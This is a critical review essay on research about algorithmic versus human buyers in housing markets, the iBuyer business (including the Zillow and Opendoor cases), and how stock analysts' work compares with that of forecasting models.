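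Digitisation might also have made it easier for human investors to find houses, even without algorithms. In the counties that algorithmic investors never entered, Raymond found no detectable change in prices, the number of sales or how long houses took to sell. But human investors' share of sales there fell by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 7.5 percent. Raymond treats this as no effect, although the fall is statistically distinguishable from zero.

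### Which houses people bought afterwards

Even if human investors bought about as many houses as before, they could have bought different ones. To find out, Raymond needed to know which houses would be hard for a model to value, and to know this before any algorithmic investor had influenced the prices.

Raymond first trained a model to predict prices from recorded features, using 80 percent of the sales from before digitisation. The model used XGBoost, a common method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Raymond then used the model to predict prices for the remaining 20 percent of sales and compared each prediction with the actual price.

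Suppose the model uses the records to predict a price of $200,000 for a house that sold for $260,000 in 2010. It has underpredicted the price by $60,000. Raymond separated the houses that the model underpredicted from those it overpredicted, divided each set into thirds by the size of the error, and then followed the houses that sold again later. Within each of these six groups, the study compares houses whose records were online by the later sale with houses in the same neighbourhood and year whose records weren't.

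The table gives the estimated effect of having the record online, with 95 percent ranges in brackets. A log point is roughly 1 percent.

| Model's error at the earlier sale | Human investors' share of purchases (percentage points) | Sale price (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most underpredicted | +3.5 (1.6 to 5.4) | +3.7 (−1.3 to 8.8) |
| Moderately underpredicted | +1.2 (−0.6 to 2.9) | +8.7 (3.8 to 13.6) |
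| Slightly underpredicted | +2.6 (0.9 to 4.3) | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) |
| Slightly overpredicted | +2.0 (0.6 to 3.4) | +1.8 (−2.6 to 6.2) |
| Moderately overpredicted | +1.3 (0.0 to 2.5) | +2.5 (−1.3 to 6.4) |
| Most overpredicted | −1.8 (−3.3 to −0.2) | +3.2 (−1.7 to 8.1) |

Human investors bought more of the houses that had sold for far more than their records suggested, and fewer of those that had sold for far less. Raymond puts the rise and the fall at about 25 percent each. The 1.8-point fall in the table fits this, since it is about a quarter of the 6.8 percent of all purchases that human investors made in this sample. Measured against the same 6.8 percent, the rise looks closer to 50 percent. It would be 25 percent if human investors had started with about 14 percent of the purchases in the most underpredicted group, but the paper does not give a starting share for each group.

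According to the study's abstract, human investors shifted toward houses that are difficult to predict, but the table supports a narrower claim. Their purchases fell only in the bottom group, the houses that the model badly overpredicts, and rose in the two middle groups, where the model was most accurate. A shift toward hard-to-predict houses in general would have raised purchases at both the top and the bottom of the table and lowered them in the middle, because houses that the model badly overpredicts are just as hard to predict as those it badly underpredicts.

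In the July 2024 draft, Raymond ranked houses only by the size of the error, not its direction. Raymond found that after digitisation, human investors became about half as likely to buy houses in the easiest tenth and almost twice as likely to buy houses in the hardest tenth. Their purchases fell in each of the seven easiest tenths. These results conflict with the later table, in which human purchases of the easiest houses went up.

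The model may have changed between versions. Its predictions were within 10 percent of the price for 40 percent of the test houses in the 2024 draft, and for roughly 90 percent in the 2025 version. The newer figure is surprisingly high, since the 2024 draft reports 59 percent for the Zestimate. Perhaps it refers to the logarithm of the price, which is what the model predicts. The natural logarithm of $200,000 is about 12.2, so a prediction within 10 percent of it could be anywhere from about $59,000 to $680,000. If so, the groups at the extremes contain some very large errors, and their cause matters a good deal.

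### Prices and owner-occupiers

The two other results for these groups are weaker than they first appear. Raymond writes in the results section that prices in the most underpredicted group rose by about 7 log points, but in the introduction gives 4 percent for hard-to-predict houses. The detailed estimates in the table above match the introduction, and their range includes zero. Prices clearly rose only in the other two underpredicted groups, where human investors' purchases rose by less.

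Raymond takes the price increase as a sign that algorithms can affect the prices of houses they aren't used to buy, because human investors who lose the standard houses bid against each other for the rest. This may be right, but the effect should be clearest in the group where human purchases rose most, and the evidence for that group is weak.

Owner-occupiers' share of purchases of the most overpredicted houses rose by 1.8 percentage points. Raymond suggests that competition from algorithms drove these buyers there from the more predictable parts of the market. But the sample includes only purchases by human investors (6.8 percent) and owner-occupiers (93.2 percent), so when the investors' share falls by 1.8 points, the owner-occupiers' share has to rise by about as much. The owner-occupier figures mirror the investors' figures in all six groups, so they are not a separate finding.

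Those two percentages also leave no share for algorithmic investors. Either Raymond left their purchases out of this part of the analysis, or they bought hardly any of these houses. If they bought hardly any, it is harder to see how they could have displaced anybody.

The six changes average a rise of about 1.5 percentage points, more than a fifth of the human investors' share, yet these investors' share of the whole market did not rise. The six groups cover about 195,000 sales, roughly 3 percent of the full sample, because a house had to be in the model's test set and then sell again to be counted. Houses that sell repeatedly may attract different buyers.

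It would help a lot to know whether human investors made the same shift in counties without any algorithmic investors. If they did, something else about digital records would have to be responsible. Raymond checks whether digitisation affected the price gap between sellers of different races, discussed below, only in counties that algorithmic investors entered, but the paper has no such check for the six groups.

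### Hidden quality or an odd sale

The specialisation explanation depends on houses in the most underpredicted group having something good about them that is missing from the records. Raymond observes only that somebody once paid much more for each house than the model predicted. The buyer may have paid for a new kitchen, or two families may have bid up the price because both wanted to live near the same relative.

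How much of a surprising price reflects lasting quality depends on the two parts of the model's error, the differences a visitor can see and the noise. If *V* is the variance of the visible differences and *N* the variance of the noise, the best simple estimate is

expected hidden quality = *V* / (*V* + *N*) × (actual price − predicted price)

For the suburban houses with unreported renovations in the earlier example, *V* was 1,600 and *N* was 100, so 94 percent of the gap between the actual and predicted price would be due to something a visitor could see. For the holiday homes, *V* was 100 and *N* was 1,600, so the share would be only 6 percent. A holiday home that once sold for $60,000 more than predicted would be worth about $3,500 more than the prediction from its records.

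The results are evidence that the errors were not entirely noise. If they had been, the six groups would have been random collections of houses, and digitisation should have had the same effect on human purchases in each. But the effects in the top and bottom groups differ by more than 5 percentage points, which is too much for chance, so something about these houses lasted from one sale to the next. Raymond could show how much of the original error lasted by reporting whether underpredicted houses sold above prediction again the second time.

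Lasting differences can also be in something other than quality, such as how recently a house was sold. According to Raymond's 2024 draft, counties tended to scan their most recent records first and work backward. A house whose record was already online would therefore often have changed hands recently. For example, an investor might buy a run-down house cheaply, renovate it and resell it to a family within the year. The first sale would put the house among the most overpredicted, its record would go online early, and its next buyer would be an owner-occupier. Enough houses like this would produce the fall at the bottom of the table even without competition from algorithms.

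Raymond has some evidence against this. House and neighbourhood characteristics, including signs of financial trouble, barely predicted which records went online early. In the 2024 draft, houses whose records were digitised late tended to have slightly more recent last sales, because they included new buildings. But the house characteristics that the study lists as controls don't include the time since the last sale, which would be easy to add.

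A further difficulty is that digitisation put past sale prices online. If a house sold for $260,000 but its other records suggest $200,000, an algorithmic investor can detect that something unusual happened. It can't tell whether the new kitchen or the grandmother explains the gap, but a person who visits usually can. On this reading, people explain an anomaly that everyone can see, which is a more limited advantage than knowing about hidden quality that the data don't reveal at all.

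### Cases where the missing information is known

The 2024 draft includes three cases that avoid the problem, because in each of them Raymond knew what was wrong with the data.

Wilson County, near Nashville, counts a room as a bedroom only if it has a certain type of closet. Its tax records list most houses as having no bedrooms. Algorithmic investors bought many houses in similar places nearby but few in Wilson County, where human investors bought heavily.

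Older houses may contain lead paint, which the United States banned from homes in 1978 and which is expensive to deal with. Algorithmic investors bought sharply more houses built just after the ban than just before it, but human investors' purchases show no such jump. A model can use the year of construction, but it can't identify which older houses contain lead paint.

Almost 220,000 houses in the database supposedly have more than 15 bedrooms or bathrooms. Algorithmic investors avoided these houses too, but human investors didn't.

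All three cases suggest that algorithmic investors avoid houses with poor records. They are better evidence for this than the six groups because they don't require guessing what a price means. But they show where algorithmic investors didn't buy, rather than where human investors moved to. In two of the three cases, the human investors' advantage is that they can count the bedrooms. Raymond notes that algorithmic firms could collect this information by hand, but aren't set up to do it.

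Wilson County also doesn't fit the later results well. The model's predictions there were much higher than the actual prices, but human investors still bought the houses.

### Did adverse selection play a part?

Human investors bought more of the houses that had sold for more than their records suggested, and fewer of those that had sold for less. The pattern in the table therefore can't be explained by algorithms taking the good houses and leaving the bad ones to everyone else, as people sometimes worry they will.

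Adverse selection against the algorithmic investors is more plausible, though a list of buyers can't distinguish it from the winner's curse described earlier.

If owners had been selling their bad houses to algorithmic investors, those investors should have ended up with many of the most overpredicted houses. Raymond reports that they bought more of these than of the most underpredicted houses, where their share was close to zero, but that they bought even more in the middle groups. The firms seem to have known the danger and mostly bought houses where little could go wrong. So adverse selection may have shaped the market mainly by deterring purchases, and purchases that were never made would leave no losses for a researcher to find.

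Human investors would then get the underpredicted houses partly because they specialise and partly because a competitor stayed away, as happens when an iBuyer declines a house.

### Nobody has shown that the human investors made money

Evidence that people have an advantage on these houses must show that they earn good returns on them, not just that they buy them. Human investors who moved into the most underpredicted group could have been finding hidden value or overpaying for houses with a history of high prices.

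Raymond's test of profits covers only purchases by algorithmic investors, and compares their margins on houses bought from Black and Hispanic sellers with their margins on houses bought from White sellers. One version measures the margin as the difference between the purchase price and the later resale price. The other replaces the resale price with the tax assessor's next valuation, since most of the houses had not been resold. If the investors had been overpaying minority sellers for houses with hidden defects, margins on those houses should have been lower, but they weren't. Raymond reports no significant difference in the text, though in four of the eight comparisons margins on houses from minority sellers were significantly higher, by about 0.6 to 1.1 log points.

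The same calculation for human investors, divided into the six groups, would largely settle whether they specialised successfully. It would have to account for repair costs, which the margins leave out and which are probably substantial for unusual houses. It would also have to compare their profits with those they made on ordinary houses in the same years, because nearly everyone who bought a house in the Southeast after 2009 and held it for a while did well.

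Staying in the market is weak evidence of skill here, because the typical human investor in this study bought so few houses that bad judgment could go unnoticed for years. The 2024 draft cites an estimate by the property company Redfin that investors lose money on one house in seven. The estimate isn't broken down by type of house or investor, but it makes it hard to assume that investors who are still buying are good at it.

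### The price gap by race

The study's main price result concerns race, and it bears on human judgment more directly than anything in the six groups. Before digitisation, Black and Hispanic owners received 5.8 log points less (about $12,000 on an average house) than White owners for houses with similar records in the same small neighbourhood. Afterwards the gap was 3.2 log points. It narrowed only where algorithmic investors arrived, and stayed at about 5.2 log points in counties that digitised without them.

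Algorithmic investors paid about the same regardless of the seller's race, and they bought a disproportionate share of minority-owned houses. They were too few to explain most of the change by themselves. Owner-occupiers and human investors also began paying minority sellers more, mainly for houses whose records were online, for which they might have to outbid an algorithm.

Some of the original gap could reflect unrecorded features. For example, owners with less money may put off repairs, which a visitor would notice. Raymond tested this on about 17,000 sales by adding information that a neural network had extracted from photographs. Exterior photographs reduced the gap from 5.9 to 5.1 log points, and interior ones made almost no further difference. But the photographs date from 2023 and the sales took place before the counties digitised, so the photographs may not show the homes as buyers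 saw them.

The behaviour of the other buyers is more persuasive. If minority-owned houses had been worth less because of defects that visitors could see, people who visited them would have had no reason to start paying more when algorithmic investors arrived. More likely, many buyers had been undervaluing these houses even though they could see the features that the records left out. In the terms used earlier, their bias *D* was large on an identifiable set of houses, and enough buyers shared it to show up in market prices, so a second human opinion would not have corrected it.

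### Four states at an early date

These four states were good places to look for an effect. Their property records are among the best in the country, while some states, such as Texas and Utah, don't make sale prices public. Worse records would lead a model to make more errors, which should leave more houses to people, but they might also keep algorithmic investors out of the market. Raymond points out that relatively few houses come up for sale in these markets and that builders cannot quickly add more. A few determined bidders can therefore move prices, though the same number might have no visible effect in a larger market with more standard goods.

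The results may also depend on the period. The study begins in 2009, just after a housing crash, when large companies were only starting to buy single-family houses. Difference-in-differences removes influences that affected every county equally, such as low interest rates, but it can't show whether algorithmic investors would have had the same effect when houses were expensive and credit was tight.

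In 2012, algorithmic investors mostly worked with bedrooms, floor area and past prices. Raymond notes that large language models and new sources of data have since expanded what prediction tools can use. Some models, such as the one behind the Zestimate, now use listing descriptions. Some of the houses in the most underpredicted group were probably there because of a renovation that any listing would mention, and an investor whose model uses listings would no longer leave those houses to people. A listing is less likely to mention the smell from a nearby farm, another of Raymond's examples, because the seller's agent has no reason to bring it up.

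## Observation: companies that buy houses by algorithm

Raymond's data show which houses each kind of investor bought, but not which investors did well on them. iBuyers are easier to judge because they resell most of their houses within months, and the deeds show both the purchase and resale prices.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 to study five of these companies (Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin). The companies bought about 6,000 houses across the five markets it covers (Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta). By 2018 they accounted for about 6 percent of all sales in Phoenix and 2 to 4 percent in the other markets.

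### How an iBuyer makes money

Owners usually sell a house by listing it with an agent. In these markets, listings that led to a sale took 91 days on average, and about 30 percent of all listings had not sold after a year. An iBuyer makes a cash offer within hours, so the owner can move without paying for two houses at once. The company then lists the empty house through the same databases that agents use. It sells about half of its houses within three months and about three quarters within six.

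Owners accept a lower price in exchange for this speed. iBuyers paid about 3.6 percent less than other buyers did for houses with the same recorded features in the same zip code and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average house. They resold houses for about 1.6 percent more than other sellers got. These two differences account for most of the gap of about 5 percent between purchase and resale prices, called the gross spread. The spread is not profit, because the company still has to pay for staff, borrowing, repairs and property tax. It also excludes the fee that iBuyers charge sellers, which was slightly higher than an agent's usual 6 percent.

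Buchak and colleagues argue that the discount doesn't mean iBuyers buy worse houses than the records suggest, because worse houses would also resell for less, and these resold for more. iBuyers don't seem to renovate much, since their listings mention renovations less often than other sellers' do. Owners rarely turned to iBuyers after failing to sell elsewhere, as fewer than 0.5 percent of iBuyer purchases followed a failed listing in the previous year, compared with 2 percent of other purchases.

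This supports the view that the discount was a price for speed, but it also suggests that iBuyers were not buying many lemons. If adverse selection held these companies back between 2013 and 2018, it did so mainly by leading them to avoid some houses. Small repairs could hide some of the losses, though, because a company that fixes a defect at its own expense can resell the house at full price and still lose money. The radio reporters Vanek Smith and Ma describe iBuyers painting a house before selling it.

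### Which houses they buy

Recorded features and local price trends explain over 80 percent of the variation in prices in sales involving an iBuyer, and 68 percent in other sales. Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers set prices from the recorded data, while other buyers also consider things like the view or a neighbour's neglected house.

That is probably true, but the figures are weak evidence for it. The records also explain iBuyers' resale prices unusually well, even though the people who buy those houses can visit them first, so the houses themselves must be more standard. Some of the gap may also be an artefact of the method, which gives every zip code its own price level in every quarter. A few thousand iBuyer sales spread thinly over that many price levels will look well explained however they were priced. Using house characteristics alone, the figures are about 50 and 40 percent.

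iBuyers tended to avoid houses that were hard to price. Buchak and colleagues fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before any iBuyer existed, and identified the features associated with large errors. Houses on big plots, for example, were harder to price because plots differ in what an owner can build on them. The researchers then compared these expected errors with iBuyers' later purchases. Within the same zip code and quarter, an expected pricing error ten points larger lowered the chance of an iBuyer purchase by 0.79 percentage points. Since iBuyers' average share over the period was 0.60 percent, a drop of that size is enough to eliminate their purchases. They bought none of the 25 percent of houses that were hardest to price.

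iBuyers also avoided houses that normally sell slowly, although the owners of those houses have the most to gain from a quick sale. The economist Gregor Matvos told Vanek Smith and Ma that iBuyers concentrate on standardised houses in a fairly narrow price range.

Adverse selection could explain why iBuyers avoid hard-to-price houses, but so could caution about noisy prices. Their returns help separate the two explanations. iBuyers earned less on the hard-to-price houses they bought than on easy ones. If their errors had been pure noise, overpayments and underpayments should have roughly cancelled out. The lower average return suggests that owners accepted more often when the offer was too high.

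Low returns on unusual houses could have other causes. These houses may take longer to sell, and a company may cut the price to get rid of an empty one. Even so, the low returns are more direct evidence of adverse selection than anything in Raymond's data.

### A model of the trade-off

Buchak and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a housing market to compare hidden quality with other obstacles to the business. Owners in the model sometimes need to move, half of them urgently, and must sell their house before buying another. They can list it or sell it to an iBuyer, which takes 15 days to complete the purchase.

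About 11 percent of the houses need a repair that isn't obvious. The owner knows about it. An ordinary buyer always finds it by inspecting the house, and the owner then has to pay. The iBuyer gets only a signal that the house is good or bad, and the signal is wrong with probability *ξ*. The chance that a house with a good signal needs the repair is therefore

P(repair | good signal) = 0.109*ξ* / [0.109*ξ* + 0.891(1 − *ξ*)]

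When *ξ* is 0.5, the signal is worthless and the chance is 10.9 percent, the same as for any house. When *ξ* is 0.25, the chance falls to 3.9 percent. But these are the odds among houses that receive an offer. Among the houses the company ends up buying, the odds are worse, because owners who would otherwise have to pay for a repair are readier to accept. The company chooses its price *p* to make the following sum as large as possible:

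Expected profit = Σ P(*r* | signal) × *A*(*p*, *r*) × (*V* − *p* − *r*)

Here *V* is what a sound house is worth to the company, *r* is the repair cost (which may be zero), and *A*(*p*, *r*) is the chance that the owner accepts. The sum runs over the possible repair costs. A lower price *p* increases the margin *V* − *p* − *r* on each house but, as with Akerlof's cars, drives away the owners of sound houses.

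The researchers set the model's unknown quantities to match conditions in 2018, including the iBuyers' market share, the discount and their avoidance of hard-to-price houses. They then changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | about 5% |
| The signal becomes worthless | just above 1% |
| Completing a purchase takes 90 days | about 0% |
| Completing a purchase takes 10 days longer, with the same accuracy | below 1% |
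| A tenant lives in the house during the resale and keeps it maintained | about 14% |
| Ordinary listings sell in about 30 days | close to 0% |
| Perfect technology | about 20% |

Hidden quality, speed and the cost of leaving houses empty all matter a great deal in this model. For example, a leaking roof does more damage when nobody lives in the house. The estimated value of *ξ* is only 0.003, so a better signal would add little on the houses that iBuyers already buy.

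These market shares come from a model, not from observation. Buchak and colleagues did observe the discount, the resale premium, the avoidance of hard-to-price houses and the low returns on them. They assumed that owners know about hidden defects, that ordinary buyers find every one, and that only the iBuyer doesn't know about them. They also used this avoidance to set the size of the information problem. In the model, the whole pattern therefore counts as adverse selection, even if some of it was ordinary caution.

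The market-share result is hard to accept as it stands because the estimated cost of the hidden repair is just $1,490. Even if every house an iBuyer bought needed the repair, the cost would be 0.6 percent of a $250,000 house, a sixth of the discount that sellers already accept. Yet the companies lose nearly four fifths of their business when they lose the signal. Buchak and colleagues attribute this to narrow margins. The result must also depend heavily on how readily owners in the model switch between an iBuyer and a listing, which is hard to check.

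The researchers tested the model against the effect of iBuyers' arrival on other people's sales, which they hadn't used to build it. In the July 2022 revision they report a close match for prices, with a ratio of price increase to market share of 1.6 in the model and 1.4 in the data. But the model's price increase is 0.8 percent and its market share is 4.88 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.16, not 1.6. The model also predicts that the share of listings selling within two weeks rises by 0.14 points, compared with 1.57 in the data. The model therefore gets the direction of both effects right but makes them about ten times too small, though neither measure tests what sellers know.

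Tomasz Piskorski, another of the economists, describes a later version of the paper in an article for Columbia Business School. In that version, the iBuyers' market share can collapse once their valuations are off by slightly more than 5 percent. The median error of Zillow's published estimates for unlisted homes is larger, though some of that error is noise that sellers can't exploit.

In their newest abstract, Buchak and colleagues extend the argument to used cars, Akerlof's original example. Dealers have long handled a much larger share of car sales than of house sales. Cars are more alike and easier to price, and a dealer can move one to wherever a buyer is. So adverse selection need not keep dealers out of a market if they can value the goods quickly and resell them soon.

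### Why Zillow stopped buying houses

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers, its iBuyer business. Piskorski puts the losses at nearly $900 million. House prices were rising in most of the country that year, so a company that bought typical houses at fair prices and held them for a few months should have made money.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the closure on the difficulty of forecasting house prices and the resulting volatility, according to Stanford's business school, where two of the economists work. One of them, Amit Seru, was not surprised, because their working paper had described the risks a year earlier.

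A bad forecast and adverse selection cause different kinds of loss. If a company expects the market to rise by 6 percent and it rises by 2, the company overpays for every house it buys that month, even when the owner knows nothing about the house that the company doesn't. With adverse selection, the company may be right about the market and still end up with houses worth less than their neighbours.

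Buchak and colleagues argue that 2021 was an especially bad year for iBuyers to expand. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67 percent of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5 percent a year earlier. Owners of good houses therefore had little reason to accept a discount for speed. In their model, when ordinary listings sell that fast, about 80 percent of the purchases that look good to the iBuyer turn out to be bad. A sensible company would buy fewer houses in those conditions, and other iBuyers seem to have done so in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding.

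This explanation is incomplete because, in the model, iBuyers buy almost nothing in a market that fast. If Zillow could keep buying from owners who had other offers within weeks, its own offers were probably high. The size of the loss also suggests that Zillow overpaid. At $1,490 per hidden repair, it would have needed about 600,000 houses with hidden defects to lose $900 million, far more than it ever bought. Hidden defects could explain the loss only if they were much worse than the economists estimated for 2018, which is possible for a company moving into kinds of houses that iBuyers had avoided.

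The two explanations can also work together. Suppose a company's forecasts are 4 percent too high in half of all months and 4 percent too low in the other half, so they are right on average. Owners can compare its offers with an agent's opinion, and they accept 1,000 offers in a month when the forecast is too high but only 200 in a month when it is too low. Across those 1,200 purchases, the company overpays by an average of 2.7 percent. This can happen even if owners know nothing about hidden defects such as a leaking roof, because they only need to notice that an offer is generous.

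Overpriced offers therefore look like the main cause of Zillow's losses, though selection by sellers probably added to those losses. Comparing each house's price change between purchase and resale with the change in local prices would show how much each cause contributed. If Zillow's houses kept pace with the local market, the forecasts caused the losses, but if they sold for less than similar houses nearby, Zillow had bought the worse ones.

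### Opendoor's change of course

Opendoor survived the period but later shrank. Its quarterly purchases fell from 3,504 in the third quarter of 2024 to 1,169 a year later, according to Real Estate News (2025). The company had been making low offers to leave itself a wide spread, which should protect a buyer when prices are uncertain.

In November 2025 Kaz Nejatian, chief executive since that September, said that wide spreads cause adverse selection. As in the three-house example, a buyer who lowers an offer loses the better houses first, so the lower price may not increase profit.

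RISMedia quotes Nejatian calling it "a bad strategy" to slow down purchases to get a significant spread. Opendoor's finance chief, Christy Schwartz, similarly told investors that the previous strategy had put "spread over quality" and that clearing the homes bought under it was reducing margins, according to The Motley Fool's *Opendoor (OPEN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The company then cut its spreads and rebuilt its inspection process.

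The table shows what happened next. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) gives the figures to June 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives those for the following quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the houses sold and any write-downs of houses still in stock. Contribution margin excludes those write-downs but subtracts the direct costs of holding and selling houses.

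| Quarter ending | Houses bought | Houses sold | Gross margin | Contribution margin | Listed for over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 8.2% | 4.4% | 36% |
| September 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 7.2% | 2.2% | 51% |
| December 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 7.7% | 1.0% | 33% |
| March 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10.0% | 4.4% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 9% |
| September 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 3.7% | 4–4.5% (August forecast) | 18% |

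Opendoor's results up to June 2026 fit well with Nejatian's account that better offers brought in better houses. Its contribution margin rose from 1.0 to 5.8 percent in six months while its purchases more than doubled. If the company had started paying more for the same houses, its margin should have fallen.

However, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Opendoor spent late 2025 clearing old stock, and its margins are usually higher in the second quarter than in the third. Comparing June 2026 with June 2025 avoids the seasonal difference and shows a margin increase of only 1.4 points. The share of slow-selling houses would have fallen even if nothing had improved, because houses bought last month can't have been on the market for 120 days.

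Among other changes, Opendoor also began offering mortgages to its buyers and expanded a scheme called Cash Now, More Later, which pays the seller some of the money at once and a further amount that depends on the resale. Owners who know of a hidden defect have less reason to choose this scheme, because they would bear part of the loss. If the scheme reduced adverse selection, that would support Nejatian's diagnosis, but it would also mean that narrower spreads explain only part of the improvement.

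Early results for new purchases can also mislead because the houses that sell first are usually the ones a company priced well, while its mistakes remain unsold. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Opendoor reported that the houses it had bought that October were selling more than twice as fast as those from October 2024, and it praised their margins. Just over half of the October 2025 houses had sold or were under contract.

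The September 2026 quarter was much worse. Opendoor bought over four times as many houses as a year earlier but sold only slightly more, and ended the quarter with an inventory worth $2.57 billion. It wrote down its unsold houses by $53 million, which took about 5 percentage points off its gross margin. The share of houses listed for over 120 days doubled, even though the many new purchases would normally lower it. Most of the older houses had sold by then, so the company must have bought many of these slow-selling houses under the new strategy.

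Opendoor blamed a slower housing market, and a rival's results support this. Johansen (2026), in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that Offerpad also missed its forecast, with revenue of $78.1 million instead of the expected $90 million to $100 million. Offerpad said that a rapid rise in mortgage rates had slowed sales, and it cut its purchases. But Opendoor might also have been paying too much for houses. In the June quarter it had signed 6,908 purchase contracts after spending only $5 million on marketing, compared with $81 million in mid-2022, when it last signed more than 6,000. The company presents this as a sign of a better product, but overgenerous offers would also attract owners with as little marketing.

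Opendoor's explanations for its bad results are weak evidence of what caused them. A new chief executive has a reason to blame the previous strategy, and any company would rather blame mortgage rates than its own pricing. Opendoor could find out more by randomly varying the spread on similar houses in the same city and month. If the houses it bought at wide spreads later sold for less than it had predicted, and the others didn't, neither mortgage rates nor the season could explain the difference.

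Nejatian's diagnosis is still some evidence, because it was an admission by an algorithmic buyer's chief executive that informed sellers had been profiting at the company's expense. Together with the low returns that Buchak and colleagues found on hard-to-price houses, it suggests that adverse selection in this market hurts the algorithmic buyer. This fits Raymond's finding that human investors moved toward underpredicted houses. The conclusion doesn't extend to houses that an iBuyer declines to bid on, because their owners received no offer to accept or refuse.

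## Observation: stock analysts and lenders

If people move toward the cases that models predict badly, the same shift should appear in other occupations where people choose their cases and compete with software. Stock analysts at brokerage firms and investment banks are a good test because they forecast companies' earnings and share prices and have some say in which companies they follow. Lenders are another, because many now receive an automated credit score and then decide how far to trust it.

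### Analysts and heavily discussed stocks

Grennan and Michaely, in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, followed about 5,900 analysts from 2010 to 2016. They measured a stock's exposure to AI by the number of social media posts about it each quarter. Their data came from TipRanks, a company whose software turns such posts and other information into a rating for each stock. Apple, Facebook and Tesla drew about 100 times as many posts as Starbucks or Coca-Cola. They reason that more posts about a stock give software more to work with and leave analysts less to discover. Michaely has a stake in TipRanks and sits on its board, so he stood to gain from evidence that ratings like these compete with analysts.

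Simply comparing stocks that attract many posts with stocks that attract few could mislead. Clients always want to hear about Apple, so analysts may keep covering it even if software has made their work on it less valuable. Grennan and Michaely therefore needed an instrument, meaning something that changes the number of posts about a stock but gives analysts no other reason to drop it. They chose the length of headlines in the newspaper *USA Today*. An editor who has little room left after the advertisements writes a short headline, short headlines attract more clicks, and some of those readers post about the story. Length varies a lot even for the same news, and newspaper headlines about one Wells Fargo scandal in September 2016 ran from 27 to 111 characters. The researchers used headline length to predict the number of posts, then checked whether analysts avoided the stocks with more predicted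 posts.

The effects below are in percentage points per quarter and are derived from the study's standardised estimates. Each is the effect of a one standard deviation rise in exposure, which for an analyst means covering about 2.4 more of the busiest stocks.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Direct comparison | Using headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst leaves the profession | 3.9% | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| One of the most accurate analysts leaves | 0.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
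| Analyst starts covering a stock | 28.1% | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Analyst stops covering a stock | 4.8% | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Grennan and Michaely rely on the last column. They estimate that departures rose 15 percent relative to the usual rates, and about 60 percent among the most accurate quarter of analysts. Analysts who stayed were 7 percent less likely to start covering a busy stock and 10 percent more likely to drop one, though the detailed estimate for dropping is about 8 percent.

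The finding that analysts drop busy stocks more often than quiet ones depends entirely on the instrument. In the direct comparison, they drop busy stocks slightly less often. The instrument may have corrected a real bias, but if it is flawed, nothing else supports the finding. The finding that analysts take up fewer busy stocks is safer because it appears with both methods. The evidence on departures is in between, since it weakens when analysts are compared only with others at the same employer.

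One possible flaw is that headlines are about 0.7 characters shorter when a company has just reported its earnings. Grennan and Michaely describe headline length as unrelated to important news, but this difference is too consistent to be chance. It probably matters little, because it is tiny compared with the average length of 51 characters and they adjust for the number of news events.

A bigger problem is that the extra posts may contain little new information. If a catchy headline leads a thousand people to repeat the same story, a model has hardly anything new to learn from. In later slides, Grennan and Michaely reply that short headlines also increase the number of posts they class as "smart". Still, analysts might avoid a widely discussed stock simply because they would struggle to add anything, whether or not software predicts it well.

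### Plenty of data does not make a stock predictable

Counting posts measures how much people talk about a stock, and a model may predict a widely discussed stock well or badly. Tesla had a huge number of posts, but investors disagreed for years about what it was worth. A regional manufacturer with steady orders may have almost no posts and be easy to forecast from its accounts. An analyst who drops Tesla for the manufacturer has moved to a stock with fewer posts that may also be easier to predict.

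One of Grennan and Michaely's own results supports the same conclusion. Among the stocks that an analyst covered in the same year, forecasts were less accurate for those with more posts. Their estimates also hold company size constant, so they do not show analysts moving from large companies to small ones. In interviews, analysts said AI was fairly accurate for the largest companies but less accurate for small and medium-sized ones. That fits the specialisation explanation, but analysts are not the best judges of where AI fails, because it threatens their jobs.

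*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) directly compares stock analysts' forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead with a model's forecasts for the same companies. The model was trained on company filings, industry trends and economic data, but not on analysts' forecasts. The paper's 2022 draft covers forecasts from 2001 to 2018. The model's forecast was closer to the actual price than the analyst's 55.9 percent of the time.

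Analysts did relatively well on small companies, companies in financial distress, companies whose shares rarely trade, and companies with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. The model did relatively well where there was a lot of public information. This second finding is the closest link to Grennan and Michaely, because it suggests that analysts who avoid data-rich stocks are avoiding some of the stocks on which a model has the advantage. But Apple and Facebook have many intangible assets as well as a lot of data, so the two studies have different implications for some stocks.

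An analyst's advantage over the model is also different from the analyst's accuracy. Suppose an analyst's forecasts are off by 10 percent for a supermarket chain's share price and 40 percent for a failing airline's, while the model's are off by 8 and 50 percent. The analyst should specialise in the airline, but a client who sees only the analyst's record will see the forecasts get much worse.

Most of the model's overall lead came from analysts' predictable biases. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to estimate and remove these biases, the analysts' share of wins rose from about 44 to 48 percent, closing 69 percent of the gap to 50 percent. In Raymond's equations, the analysts' extra information was worth nearly as much as the model's reading ability, but the bias *D* offset much of that value.

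Adding the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs let the model use the analysts' information while still making the forecast itself. The combined model beat the original 55.8 percent of the time and avoided 32 percent of the original's extreme errors. The other extreme errors remained, either because analysts missed them too or because nobody could have foreseen the price. Analysts contributed most on distressed companies and those with intangible assets or thinly traded shares.

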